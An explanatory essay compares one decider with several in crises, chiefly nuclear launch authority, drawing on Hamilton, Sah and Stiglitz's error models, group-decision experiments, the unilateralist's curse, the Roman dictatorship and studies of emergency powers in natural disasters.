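# One Executive or Several: Who Should Decide in a Crisis, and What It Does to Catastrophic Risk

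## What it means to give one person the decision

Some emergencies threaten many lives and give a government only hours or minutes to decide whether to take a drastic step, such as evacuating a city or firing a weapon. Constitutions and military rules usually settle in advance whether one person makes that decision or several people must agree. This affects the risk of catastrophe because people in a hurry sometimes act on false information or fail to act on true information. Writers on government debated the question long before nuclear weapons raised the stakes and shortened the time available to decide.

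Much of the modern argument is based on a scenario in which officers watching satellite and radar data tell the president of the United States that missiles are on their way. According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the American coast in about half that time. Checking the data and transmitting an order use up part of the half hour, so some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning, review the options and answer. Launching in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war, while waiting during a real attack could allow it to destroy part of the American arsenal and the command system that passes on orders.

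### Sole, joint and dispersed authority

Under *sole authority*, one named person may decide without anyone else's consent. The American president has this authority over the use of nuclear weapons. The president can ask the generals for advice, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the order. Under *joint authority*, two or more people must agree before anything happens. Russia appears to work this way. Its military doctrine gives the decision to the president, but *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) describes a launch procedure that requires the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to act together. Under *dispersed authority*, any one of several people or bodies can act without the others. A government creates it by predelegation, which means giving subordinates permission in advance to use nuclear weapons if set conditions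 arise.

People who want to spread power often fail to distinguish joint authority, where several people must agree before acting, from dispersed authority, where each may act alone. Suppose three officials receive the missile warning. One doubter can prevent a launch if all three must agree, whereas one frightened official can cause a launch if each may order it alone. How much difference this makes depends on how often the officials err and whether they err together. Sole authority is therefore less restrictive than joint authority but more restrictive than dispersed authority, so whether it counts as a restraint depends on what it replaces.

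Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that President Truman gave the president alone the decision to use nuclear weapons in order to limit the scope of his generals at the end of the Second World War. Under the bombing order of July 1945, reproduced in *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the air force was to drop the first bomb on one of four Japanese cities once the weather allowed, and further bombs on the listed cities as soon as the project staff had them ready. The secretary of war and the army's chief of staff had approved the order, which did not require anyone to consult the president again before the second or third bomb. Truman took control of nuclear use that August, and the National Security Council wrote the president's authority into policy in 1948.

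Permission to use a weapon is also different from the ability to use it. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (nuclear command, control and communications), points out that American missile submarines in the Cold War could fire even if the crew had lost contact with the national command, and that British submarines carry everything they need to launch. A state can therefore give one person sole legal authority to launch while its submarine crews also have the ability to do so. That ability may be further divided within a vessel. Knight-Boyle reports that launching from an American submarine takes four people, including the captain. The four act jointly, but their task is to carry out an authentic order, not to judge whether the war is a good idea.

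If a leader can go ahead after a colleague says no, that colleague is only an adviser and holds no part of the decision. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the chain of command. The president may choose not to ask for advice, may ignore it, or may be unable to reach advisers in a sudden crisis. Advisers can still influence the decision, but only if there is time for a conversation. The Congressional Research Service expects that officers' doubts about the legality of an order would probably lead to consultation and a changed order rather than an outright refusal.

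How long one person holds the decision also matters. Ancient Rome ordinarily had two consuls of equal rank and appointed a single dictator when invasion or sedition threatened the state. The American president holds the power to launch nuclear weapons at all times, as the Defense Department reaffirmed in 2024. That power includes first use, which means using nuclear weapons before an enemy does. A shortage of minutes is a good reason to have one decider while missiles are in the air, but not at other times, so a standing power needs some other defence. But temporary powers require somebody to declare when the emergency begins and ends, and the person who gains power from the declaration is a poor judge of both.

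### Two kinds of error

*Wrongful action* is taking a drastic step that the facts did not warrant, such as launching on a false alarm. *Missed action* is failing to take a drastic step that the facts did warrant, or taking it too late. Both definitions depend on the facts, not on how sensibly the decider reasoned, so a president who launches on convincing but false data has still taken wrongful action. People disagree about what the facts warrant. Someone who believes no attack could justify nuclear retaliation would never count a decision not to launch as missed action.

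A rule that makes drastic steps harder to take will, other things equal, reduce wrongful action and increase missed action, but the two errors need not deserve equal weight. Under missile attack, waiting may leave a second chance to respond, because American bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines might survive the strike. Dumbacher notes that current policy lets a president "ride out" an attack, with terrible loss of life, and retaliate with what remains. Launching a missile by mistake leaves no such chance. In a flood, acting too late is the worse error, since people drown if an evacuation comes late, while an unnecessary one costs money and loses some public trust. The same rule may therefore suit one emergency and be wrong for another.

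### Hamilton's argument for a single executive

The classic case for one decider is Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 70*, published in March 1788. It urged New Yorkers to ratify the proposed United States constitution, which put executive power in a single president. Hamilton assumed that a government needs an energetic executive, above all against foreign attack, and he listed unity first among the sources of that energy. He wrote that one man would act with far more decision, activity, secrecy and dispatch than any larger number, and that each added person would reduce these qualities.

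Hamilton saw two ways to destroy unity. A state can appoint several magistrates of equal rank, as Rome did with its consuls, or it can appoint one magistrate and require him to get a council's consent. In his view, a council that only advised did not destroy unity. New Jersey's governor could consult a council, but Hamilton read the state's constitution to mean that the council's resolutions did not bind the governor, so he listed New Jersey with New York as the two states with a truly single executive.

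Much of the essay is about quarrels between colleagues. People oppose a plan because they had no part in making it or dislike those who did, and once they have objected openly, pride keeps them opposed. Hamilton thought a legislature could tolerate this and even benefit from it, since argument there encourages caution and ends when a law passes. In an executive, the quarrel continues while officials carry out the plan, so the policy becomes slower and less consistent.

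His other main argument is about responsibility. When several people share a decision, each can blame the rest, and the public cannot tell whom to censure or remove. New York's governor, for example, shared only the power to appoint officials with a council. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council and its members blamed his nominations. Hamilton also rejected the maxim that power is safer in several hands. He argued that the public can watch one man closely, whereas a council of six to a dozen is small enough for a cunning leader to unite in a plot, and its members together would have more influence than any of them alone.

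The point about speed applies directly to a missile warning, but the rest of the case transfers less well. Hamilton conceded that history offered little instruction here. He was surprised that the consuls had not done more harm, which he explained partly by their coming to divide the work, with one governing the city while the other commanded in the provinces. His reasoning about quarrels fits officials carrying out measures already settled. An order to launch nuclear weapons settles whether there will be a nuclear war at all, which looks more like the kind of question on which he thought a legislature's slowness useful. Responsibility also works mostly after the event. Voters can remove a governor who makes corrupt appointments before he makes many more, but removing a president after a nuclear exchange would repair very little. The prospect of blame might still make a president more careful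 beforehand.

### What can go wrong with one decider

If one person misreads the warning, nobody else has the power to stop the order. Knight-Boyle lists the time pressure and psychological strain of a crisis among the main worries about sole authority, because both hinder rational thinking. In a piece publicised by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn similarly object that the procedures favour speed over consultation and deliberation, and date from a different era. Defenders of the present system reply that a president can always wait for better information, and that no president or adviser today would be likely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, but that reply depends on the president being calm and well.

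Giving one person the decision depends on that person being well enough to make it, and presidents and prime ministers often are not. Researchers led by Nick Wilson at the University of Otago in New Zealand studied health information on 51 deceased leaders of the nine nuclear-armed states. Eight died of chronic disease while in office, five of them from heart attacks or strokes. Another 15 left office alive with confirmed or possible health problems that probably hastened their departure, and Wilson believes that illness probably impaired the performance of all 15. Menachem Begin of Israel spent his last year as prime minister isolated at home with severe depression. Ariel Sharon, a later prime minister, fell into a coma after a stroke. Richard Nixon drank heavily, including during a nuclear crisis over the Middle East. Incapacity can lead to an order the facts do not warrant, as when a leader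 is drunk, or to no order at all, as when a leader is in a coma.

The Otago findings establish that impairment was common, but they cannot show how often it leads to disaster, since no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. *Mental incapacity in high office* (Smith, Bhugra and colleagues, 2025) cautions that a psychiatric disorder does not by itself rule out effective leadership, and that much of the evidence on past leaders is unofficial, retrospective or uncorroborated. It also finds that many democracies have vague or untested rules on incapacity, or none at all. Concealment makes the problem worse, as when Dwight Eisenhower's doctor passed off his 1955 heart attack as a digestive upset and John F. Kennedy's aides lied about his Addison's disease, a serious chronic condition. Hamilton's claim that the public can closely watch a lone executive looks weaker given such cases.

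Bias is harder to document than illness, but Truman's first full briefing on the atomic bomb, in April 1945, suggests how it can enter a decision. The memorandum he read began by describing the bomb as a weapon that would probably win the war and save American lives, and later stated that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan." Some historians conclude that Truman inherited these assumptions and never really made a decision of his own. But a committee that had read the same memorandum might well have absorbed the same assumptions, because adding deciders corrects a bias only if they bring different information or starting beliefs.

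Advisers who depend on a leader for their posts also have a reason to agree with him, especially as he gains power. Smith and colleagues cite Saparmurat Niyazov, the president of Turkmenistan until his death in 2006, whose personality cult and centralised rule prevented any meaningful domestic pressure over his increasingly erratic conduct. Joint authority has the same problem if the people who share the decision are the leader's subordinates. A Russian defence minister who must join in a launch order, for example, serves under the president he would have to refuse. Likewise, a second signature protects the public from a leader who would abuse an emergency power for his own ends only if the second person is free to withhold it. Hamilton's warning about small councils whose members unite too easily has some force here, even for readers who reject his conclusion.

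### The always/never problem

Nuclear planners call a closely related difficulty the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and they must never go off otherwise. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, set out the dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) and explained it again to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in his testimony *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017).

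The "always" half comes from deterrence. An adversary that believes a clever first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable has a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis. The "never" half comes from the damage a single detonation could do, directly and by setting off an escalation that nobody can stop. Engineers use the phrase too, and in *Always/Never*, Sandia National Laboratories' documentary on weapons safety, "never" covers accidents, equipment failure, human mistakes and malicious intent. One safeguard is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon inert until someone enters the right code.

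Measures that help one half can harm the other. Predelegation may defeat an enemy's plan for decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the people entitled to order retaliation, but it also raises the risk that an officer confused by battle will fire without authority. Tight central control has the reverse effect, and Arceneaux adds that the longer response time leaves the arsenal more exposed to a first strike. In Narang's terms, a force that loses contact with the centre can "fail safe", so that nobody can fire without central input, or "fail deadly", so that whoever holds the weapons can still use them.

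War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* phrases the "never" half of Feaver's always/never rule as a requirement that nuclear weapons never launch without a legal order. A president who lawfully orders retaliation against missiles that do not exist has not broken that rule. The codes match, the crews obey, and the system works as designed, yet the result is a wrongful action on the largest possible scale. Perfect locks and communications would therefore solve the always/never problem without settling whether one person should decide.

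Feaver thinks people matter more than equipment. He asks whether advisers could give timely counsel and whether the president would let it shape the decision. He thinks the best reforms would give them more time to deliberate, but one that did so by making the arsenal unusable in a crisis would undermine deterrence and could make nuclear war more likely. In his view, no single balance is best, because the right one changes with technology and the adversary. He also warns of a "paradox of control", in which restrictions lead subordinates to find workarounds their superiors may not know about. A rule that several people must agree could fail in the same way if the staff who carry it out under pressure learn to proceed without one of the signatures.

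## How the number of deciders changes the risk of error

Requiring a second signature makes a mistaken launch less likely and a failure to respond more likely, and simple probability gives an idea of how much. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985) introduced the standard model, which deals with investment projects. Everyone who screens projects sometimes accepts a bad one or rejects a good one, and the model shows how these individual mistakes add up under different rules. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau passes the projects it likes to a higher bureau, so a project needs both approvals. In a polyarchy, a project that one firm turns down can still go to another, so one approval is enough. If the projects are drastic emergency measures, a hierarchy amounts to joint authority and a polyarchy to dispersed authority.

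### Adding up individual mistakes

Suppose each decider approves an unwarranted act 10% of the time and refuses a warranted one 10% of the time. Nobody has measured these rates for presidents or generals, so 10% is only an example that keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that the deciders err independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

If two people must agree, a false alarm leads to action only when both are wrong, which happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But acting in a real emergency then requires both to be right, which happens 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so missed action rises from 10% to 19%. If either person may act alone, wrongful action rises to 19% and missed action falls to 1%.

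A majority of three improves on a single decider in both respects. It is wrong only if at least two members are wrong. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, for a total of 2.8%.

| Rule | Wrongful action | Missed action |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 10% | 10% |
| Two must agree | 1% | 19% |
| Either of two may act | 19% | 1% |
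| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any of three may act | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the model to committees of any size with any required number of approvals. They proved that a simple majority is best when members are as likely to approve a bad proposal as to reject a good one, and when approving proposals at random would break even on average. If the proposals are worse than that, the best rule requires more approvals. Proposals to launch on missile warnings are very bad in this sense when nearly all the warnings are false, which favours requiring unanimity unless missing a real attack would be far worse than launching in error.

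The risk of error also depends on which act counts as drastic. In the earlier paper, Sah and Stiglitz point out that letting any one member veto a project has the same effect as requiring everyone's approval. If any one of three engineers can halt a dangerous experiment, all three must agree to continue it. Needless halts will be fairly common, but the experiment will seldom continue when it should have stopped. Likewise, a rule that lets any one person stop AI work requires everyone's agreement to continue it.

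### When a second approver pays

The best rule depends on how much harm each error does as well as on how often it happens. The expected loss from a warning is

L = p·M·C_M + (1−p)·F·C_F + D

where p is the chance that the threat is real, M and F are the rates of missed and wrongful action, C_M and C_F are their costs, and D is the cost of any delay that the rule causes. Suppose p is 1%, the two errors cost the same and delay costs nothing. Measured in units of one wrongful action, the expected loss is 0.100 with one decider, 0.012 if two must agree and 0.188 if either may act.

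The general condition takes a few lines. Let f be each person's chance of approving an unwarranted act and m the chance of refusing a warranted one. A second approver cuts wrongful action from f to f², a fall of f(1−f). Missed action rises from m to 1−(1−m)², a rise of m(1−m). The second approver is therefore worth having if

(1−p)·f(1−f)·C_F > p·m(1−m)·C_M + the cost of the extra delay

When f and m are equal, those terms cancel. If there is also no delay, the condition simplifies to C_M/C_F < (1−p)/p. When p is 1%, adding a second approver is worthwhile if a missed action does less than 99 times as much harm as a wrongful one.

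Sah and Stiglitz give a more intuitive argument for this result. Joint and dispersed authority lead to different decisions only when the two reviewers disagree. With 10% error rates, the reviewers disagree on 18% of real threats and 18% of false ones. Disagreement is therefore not evidence for or against a real threat, and the right response depends only on how likely the threat was to begin with and how bad each mistake would be.

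For a flood forecast that is right half the time, the break-even ratio is 1, and drownings are far worse than a needless evacuation, so requiring a second signature does harm. Every past warning of a nuclear missile attack has been false, which suggests that p is small for these warnings in peacetime, perhaps well under 1%. At 1%, the break-even ratio is 99. A president who holds fire can still retaliate with submarines after the missiles land, so it takes unusual assumptions to make wrongly waiting 99 times worse than wrongly starting a nuclear war. A warning is more credible in a grave crisis, and if p is 10%, the ratio falls to 9.

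Defenders of fast, single-person launch authority would object that the formula treats p as fixed. Feaver's argument about deterrence implies that a two-person rule could make an enemy more likely to strike first. That added risk could outweigh the gain from fewer mistakes if the enemy's decision really depends on the signing procedure. Submarines that can survive a strike make such dependence less plausible, because the enemy would face retaliation anyway.

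A second approver also adds less when the first rarely approves unwarranted acts. If each person approves only 1% of unwarranted acts but still refuses 10% of warranted ones, the break-even ratio at p = 1% drops from 99 to about 11. With three deciders and the original error rates, requiring unanimity gives the lowest loss if a missed action is less than 11 times as harmful as a wrongful one. Requiring a majority is best between 11 and 891 times, and letting any one of the three act is best above that. Majority rule is therefore the best choice across a wide range of views about the relative harm of the two errors, provided there is time to poll three people.

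Delay may matter most in a real emergency. Suppose the second official cannot be reached half the time and nothing happens without both signatures. The chance of wrongful action falls further, to 0.5%, but the chance of missed action jumps to 59.5%, and the break-even ratio falls from 99 to 19. Sah and Stiglitz note in their 1988 paper that members who review a proposal at the same time lose less time than officials who review it one after another. Three people on a conference call might therefore decide faster than two in sequence, unless disagreement slows them down.

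People may also behave differently once they know somebody else will check their work. In the 1985 model, deciders who choose their own standards set a lower bar for approval in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy. A second approver can still reduce error, since each member of a pair would have to approve nearly 32% of unwarranted acts before the two together did as badly as one person who approves 10%. But the adjustment can also favor dispersed authority. In an example from Sah and Stiglitz, the polyarchy did better when most projects were bad, because each firm became stricter and good projects still got a second chance. The errors in that example have a maximum size, so a firm can reject every bad project by setting its bar high enough. In a crisis, a false alarm can look exactly like an attack, and any bar that kept it out would then keep out real attacks too.

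### When deciders make the same mistake

The fall from 10% to 1% assumes that the two people err independently, but officials looking at the same screen may not. Suppose that in half of all false alarms both see the same false display and always reach the same judgment. They then take wrongful action 10% of the time in that half and 1% in the other, an average of 5.5%. Adding the second approver therefore brings only about half the benefit. If the pair judge real threats independently, missed action stays at 19%, so the break-even ratio falls from 99 to about 50.

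Requiring more signatures does little about this. In the same example, a hundred people who all had to agree would still wrongly act 5% of the time, because half of the false alarms would deceive all of them. They would also almost never respond to a real attack. Adding one approver who watches a different kind of sensor helps more than adding several who read the same summary.

Laboratory experiments give some idea of how much real groups gain. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, Blinder and Morgan (2000) tested whether groups decide more slowly than individuals and whether they decide better. Blinder had been vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and left thinking that committees are slow to change course. The subjects, mostly Princeton undergraduates, played the same games alone and in groups of five.

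In the first game, a computer drew coloured balls from an electronic urn that began half red and half blue. At some point in the first ten draws the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and the players had to say which colour it was. They started each round with 40 points, gained 60 for the right colour and lost one point for each draw their guess came before or after the change. The 100 students each played 30 rounds alone. The 20 groups each played 60 rounds, half by majority rule and half by unanimous decision.

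Groups named the wrong colour 10.7% of the time, compared with 15.7% for individuals. Groups waited an average of 6.6 draws after the change and individuals 6.4, a difference that could easily be chance. Part of the groups' advantage in accuracy came from early rounds, when people were still learning. Without the first ten rounds of each kind of play, the accuracy gap shrank from 5 percentage points to 2.9.

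In the second game, students who had taken some economics set interest rates in a simple model of the economy for 20 quarters. At a random moment, a change in government spending began to push unemployment up or down. The players saw only unemployment and inflation, which also varied at random, and had to work out what was happening. Individuals' first rate change was in the wrong direction 15.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for groups. Groups again needed no more data before acting, with an average lag of 2.30 quarters against 2.45 for individuals. Groups averaged 88.3 points out of 100 and individuals 85.3. The groups' scores also varied much less from round to round, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4.7 points against 10.1. For catastrophic risk, the narrower spread may matter more than the higher average.

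Blinder and Morgan measured speed in draws and quarters, not minutes, so their finding does not contradict Hamilton's view that every added person would make an executive slower. They did not time the players, but they were "quite certain" that groups took longer by the clock. The extra time hardly matters when setting interest rates, but it matters a great deal to a president with less than ten minutes to decide, so the finding about speed is little help with missile warnings.

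The accuracy figures are more useful because they suggest how far real groups fall short of independence. If five people each err independently 15.7% of the time, their majority will be wrong about 3% of the time. The groups were wrong 10.7% of the time in the first game, which is about 39% of the improvement that independent voting would have brought. In the second game they were wrong 9.5% of the time, which is just under half of that improvement. A likely reason is that all five members watched the same balls or the same economic figures, so an unlucky run misled everyone. The comparison is rough because groups also chose when to stop and guess.

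Unanimity and majority rule produced nearly identical results. Groups chose the right colour in 89.5% of rounds under unanimity and 89.2% under majority rule, whereas under the simple model the difference should have been large. Once three or four players agreed, the others usually went along at once under either rule. Students who had just met had little reason to hold out, and officials who depend on a president for their jobs may have even less. Players also had no way to refuse for good. A deadlocked group drew another ball and lost a point, but a deadlocked pair of officials might let the deadline pass.

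*Committees versus individuals*, an experiment with students at the London School of Economics, again found that committees of five made better decisions than individuals. Majority voting explained some of the gain, but a significant part also came from sharing information and seeing how others voted. Sah and Stiglitz leave this out, since their deciders pass on only a yes or a no. The experiment suggests that a sole decider who listens to colleagues could get some of the benefit of a committee without giving them a veto. *Leadership in Groups*, a later study by Blinder and Morgan, found that groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one, and that groups of eight did only very slightly better than groups of four.

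These experiments don't measure how groups handle rare catastrophes. The students practised, played dozens of rounds, knew the odds or the rules behind the changes, and stood to win about $20. They weren't frightened or short of sleep. The experiments are also too small to detect rare failures. Even if the groups had played all 400 rounds of the interest-rate game perfectly, their true failure rate could still have been as high as 0.7%, which would be alarming for nuclear launches. The results do support the modest claim that a few people talking a problem through make fewer ordinary mistakes than one person alone.

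### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several people can act alone, each additional person adds another chance of a mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of N people independently has a probability q of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1−(1−q)^N. With five people and a 5% error rate, that chance is 22.6%. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%.

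Nobody has to be selfish or reckless for this to happen. In the model, everyone wants the best for all, and people underestimate the value of acting as often as they overestimate it. But the most optimistic person determines what the group does. This is similar to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). Bostrom and colleagues give the real example of Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits for hunting in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. Many others could have brought in wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

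Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite risk, that the group fails to act when it should. If five people must all agree and each independently refuses in error 5% of the time, the group will miss 22.6% of the occasions when it should act, because the most pessimistic member decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, though they accept that some vetoes presumably reflect national interests rather than different judgements of the common good.

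The simplest way to reduce this risk is for the deciders to talk first, but that takes time, and well-informed people often still disagree. Another is for each person to imagine being the only one in favour of acting, which should make him suspect that the others have seen something he has missed. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much extra caution this justifies when the true value of acting and people's errors in estimating it both follow a standard bell curve. With two people able to act, each should act only if the apparent benefit is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. They doubt that real people could do such calculations.

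A third solution is to let one person decide for everyone, roughly as Truman did when he took the use of atomic bombs out of his generals' hands. Bostrom and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of choosing the tallest person. With five people who each have a 5% error rate, this lowers the chance of wrongful action from 22.6% to 5%, but it offers no protection if the chosen person has poor judgement. A majority vote among the five would lower the chance to about 0.1% if their errors were independent. Bostrom and colleagues add that voting corrects biases only to the extent that the voters do not all share them.

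Bostrom and colleagues also raise a doubt about their own advice, because many advances in history came from people who acted against the opinion of nearly all their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most officials with access to the documents would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have usefully counteracted deference to authority in times when it was strong. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its objection on their concession that many advances came from such people.

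The objection is a good one for science and journalism, where a society can try many things, keep what works and recover from most failures. It is much weaker for a nuclear launch, since no number of successful mavericks could make up for one who starts a nuclear war. Even there, it supports letting a lone dissenter warn people or hold up a launch, because those acts are easier to undo.

### Differences between leaders

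So far we have assumed that every leader has the same error rate, but some are surely more dangerous than others. For example, ten leaders might each face one false alarm, nine with a 0.1% chance of launching and the tenth with a 10% chance. The nine together contribute 0.9 percentage points of risk and the tenth contributes 10, so the tenth accounts for 92% of the total. The average chance of launching is about 1.1%, which isn't close to any individual leader's chance.

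Halving the risk from the nine careful leaders through better training would remove only 4% of the total risk, while replacing the reckless leader with another careful one would remove about 91%. Almost any reliable check on the reckless leader would have a similar effect. Requiring the consent of a careful colleague who judged independently would cut his risk from 10% to 0.01%, but the risk would stay at 10% if the colleague always gave in. A country might go through nine presidents without learning whether the colleague would refuse a reckless one, so a long run of calm leaders is weak evidence that a check would work or that none is needed.

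Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, made a related argument about whole societies by comparing rulers to investment managers. A family that gives all its money to one manager may earn the same average return as one that splits it equally among ten, but its results will vary more. Similarly, a dictatorship may get an exceptionally good or exceptionally bad ruler. Sah stressed that a bad dictator can do so much damage that the country performs poorly for a long time afterwards, which makes the bad outcomes more important than the good ones.

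Sah also discusses arguments for having fewer deciders. A single authority can coordinate more easily, and a country that depends heavily on a few people has good reason to choose them carefully. He thinks the second advantage fades because candidates learn how to pass the selection and nobody can foresee which qualities future leaders will need.

Sah's comparison works only when power can be divided so that each holder's mistakes stay within his own share. A country can divide flood response this way among ten regional governors, but it can't divide the power to launch, because each person who holds that power can start a whole war. If all ten leaders in the earlier example held it at once, the chance that a false alarm led to a launch would be 10.8%, slightly higher than if the reckless leader held it alone.

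It is hard to measure how much the choice of leader matters in practice. Comparing a country's economic growth before and after an election can mislead, because presidents are more likely to lose when the economy is doing badly, as Olken (2012) explained in a lecture. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders who died in office. The timing of such deaths appears unrelated to economic and social conditions, according to *National Leadership and Economic Growth*. If growth changes afterwards, the change of leader is a plausible cause. According to Kellogg Insight's magazine article about the research, also titled *Do Leaders Matter?*, the data covered 1,108 leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these leaders, 65 died in office of natural causes and 12 in accidents.

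Jones and Olken found that growth shifted after these deaths, and that individual leaders mattered most in autocracies that placed few constraints on them. That fits Sah's expectation that concentrated power makes results depend more on who holds it. The sample included only 22 democratic leaders, so the study could have missed a modest effect in democracies. Autocracies also differ from democracies in many ways besides how many people can block a decision.

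Leaders' effects on economic growth are weak evidence about the risk of nuclear war. Growth reflects thousands of decisions over several years, many of them made by other people, while a launch order is one decision made in minutes. A leader's economic record may also be a poor guide to how cautious they would be under attack. Jones and Olken give some reason to think that leaders differ more in their effects when fewer people can refuse them. But one leader could be a hundred times more likely than another to launch on a false alarm without that difference appearing in the growth figures.

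## Emergency powers and deaths in natural disasters

A country can limit the damage a bad leader does by granting exceptional powers only during emergencies. Rome tried this more than two thousand years ago, and nine out of ten national constitutions now contain rules for emergencies. Researchers can best test whether such rules save lives by studying natural disasters, because floods and earthquakes strike many countries every year, whereas there are no statistics on nuclear wars.

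### The Roman dictatorship

In a crisis, either of Rome's two consuls could name a dictator, who then outranked them both. The Senate usually advised the consul and often suggested a particular man, but the consul made the nomination alone, at night, and didn't need his colleague's agreement. *The role and development of the Roman dictatorship over three centuries* (University of Michigan Press) reports that the Romans used the office at least 85 times, against threats from invasions to conspiracies. Some dictators handled routine tasks, such as holding elections while the consuls were away at war.

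A Roman dictator had nearly sole authority over his task, but a consul decided whether to appoint one and could refuse. In 133 BC the Senate wanted to act against the reformer Tiberius Gracchus, but the consul would not cooperate, so there was no dictator. A dictator was also supposed to keep to his task. In 363 BC Lucius Manlius Capitolinus, appointed to hammer a ritual nail into a temple wall, began raising troops for a war. He had to resign, and he faced prosecution the next year. Other magistrates stayed in office under a dictator, and he needed the Senate's permission to draw public money.

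Many accounts say that a dictator could serve for at most six months. The historian Mark Wilson doubts that this was a binding rule, according to *Dictator* (2022), a review of his book in Bryn Mawr Classical Review. The ancient historians Livy and Dionysius mention the limit for the first dictators, but some later ones served longer. The firmer custom was to resign as soon as the task was complete. Of the 66 dictators whose cases Wilson could examine, only one tried to stay beyond his mandate. Wilson attributes this to the dictator's isolation, since before the first century BC he could not count on an army loyal to him personally. The reviewer thinks that point is debatable. If Wilson is right, dictators gave up power as much because they lacked the means to keep it as because of the rules.

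After winning a civil war with his own troops, Sulla induced an assembly in 82 BC to pass a law making him dictator. The law bypassed the consuls, gave him the open-ended task of writing laws and reconstituting the state, and granted him immunity for everything he had done or would do. He resigned a few years later, but only because he judged his work finished. Caesar was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, then for about a year. He received a ten-year term in 46 BC, and early in 44 BC he became dictator with no end date. Assassins killed him within weeks, and Mark Antony abolished the office.

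Modern constitutions generally treat emergency powers as temporary, as Rome did, and many set a time limit or require the legislature's consent. Fewer follow the Roman rule that one person declares the emergency and another receives the powers. In many countries the chief executive both declares the emergency and receives the powers. Some constitutions also let the executive dissolve parliament, the body best placed to object, whereas a Roman dictator had to work alongside the Senate and the other magistrates.

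### How Bjørnskov and Voigt measured emergency powers

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt introduced an index for comparing emergency constitutions in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2016). An emergency constitution is the part of a constitution that sets out who may declare an emergency and what powers follow. The index scores six of its features between 0 and 1, with higher scores for arrangements more favorable to the executive.

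Three of the features measure how easy it is to declare an emergency: who may declare one, who else must consent, and what events justify it. The other three measure what the executive gains: whether it may dissolve parliament, whether it may suspend basic rights, and whether it may seize property and censor the media. Separating the two groups is useful here because only the first covers how many people must agree to an emergency.

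Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, used the index to test whether stronger powers save lives. They took every year from 1990 to 2011 in which a country had a natural disaster that affected at least one in a thousand of its people. This gave up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries, and governments had declared an emergency in 23% of them. Their equation was

ln(killed) = α + β·ln(affected) + γ·INEP + δ·X + υ·D + ε

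where ln is the natural logarithm, INEP stands for the scores on the index, X is a set of other characteristics of the country, D marks the year, the region and the country's legal tradition, and ε is whatever the rest leaves unexplained. X includes income, population, land area, openness to trade, government spending and the form of government. They also included the previous year's deaths, partly because some disasters run over into a new year. A positive γ means that, among countries alike in all these respects and with the same number of people affected, those with higher scores lost more lives.

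Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in natural disasters where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. The result held when they left out the OECD's mostly rich member states. They had expected fewer deaths, since a government that can commandeer boats or cross private land should be able to rescue people faster. The ease of declaring an emergency made no significant difference overall.

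They call the finding unexpected and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. In the early 1930s, for example, Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic responded to a hurricane by declaring martial law and imposing "emergency taxes", then used the disaster to entrench a dictatorship that lasted for decades. The wider data fit this explanation, since larger disasters were followed by more regulation, higher government spending and worse abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, in countries whose constitutions offered more emergency powers. Officials occupied with these activities may do less to help disaster victims, and restrictions may also obstruct private relief.

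### What the result says about a single decider

When Bjørnskov and Voigt tested the six features one at a time, the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the link with deaths. That power has little to do with how many people decide or how fast. A constitution can withhold it from a president who acts alone, or grant it in full to a cabinet and parliament acting together. The finding is therefore evidence against broad powers, whoever holds them, but only weak evidence against letting one person decide alone.

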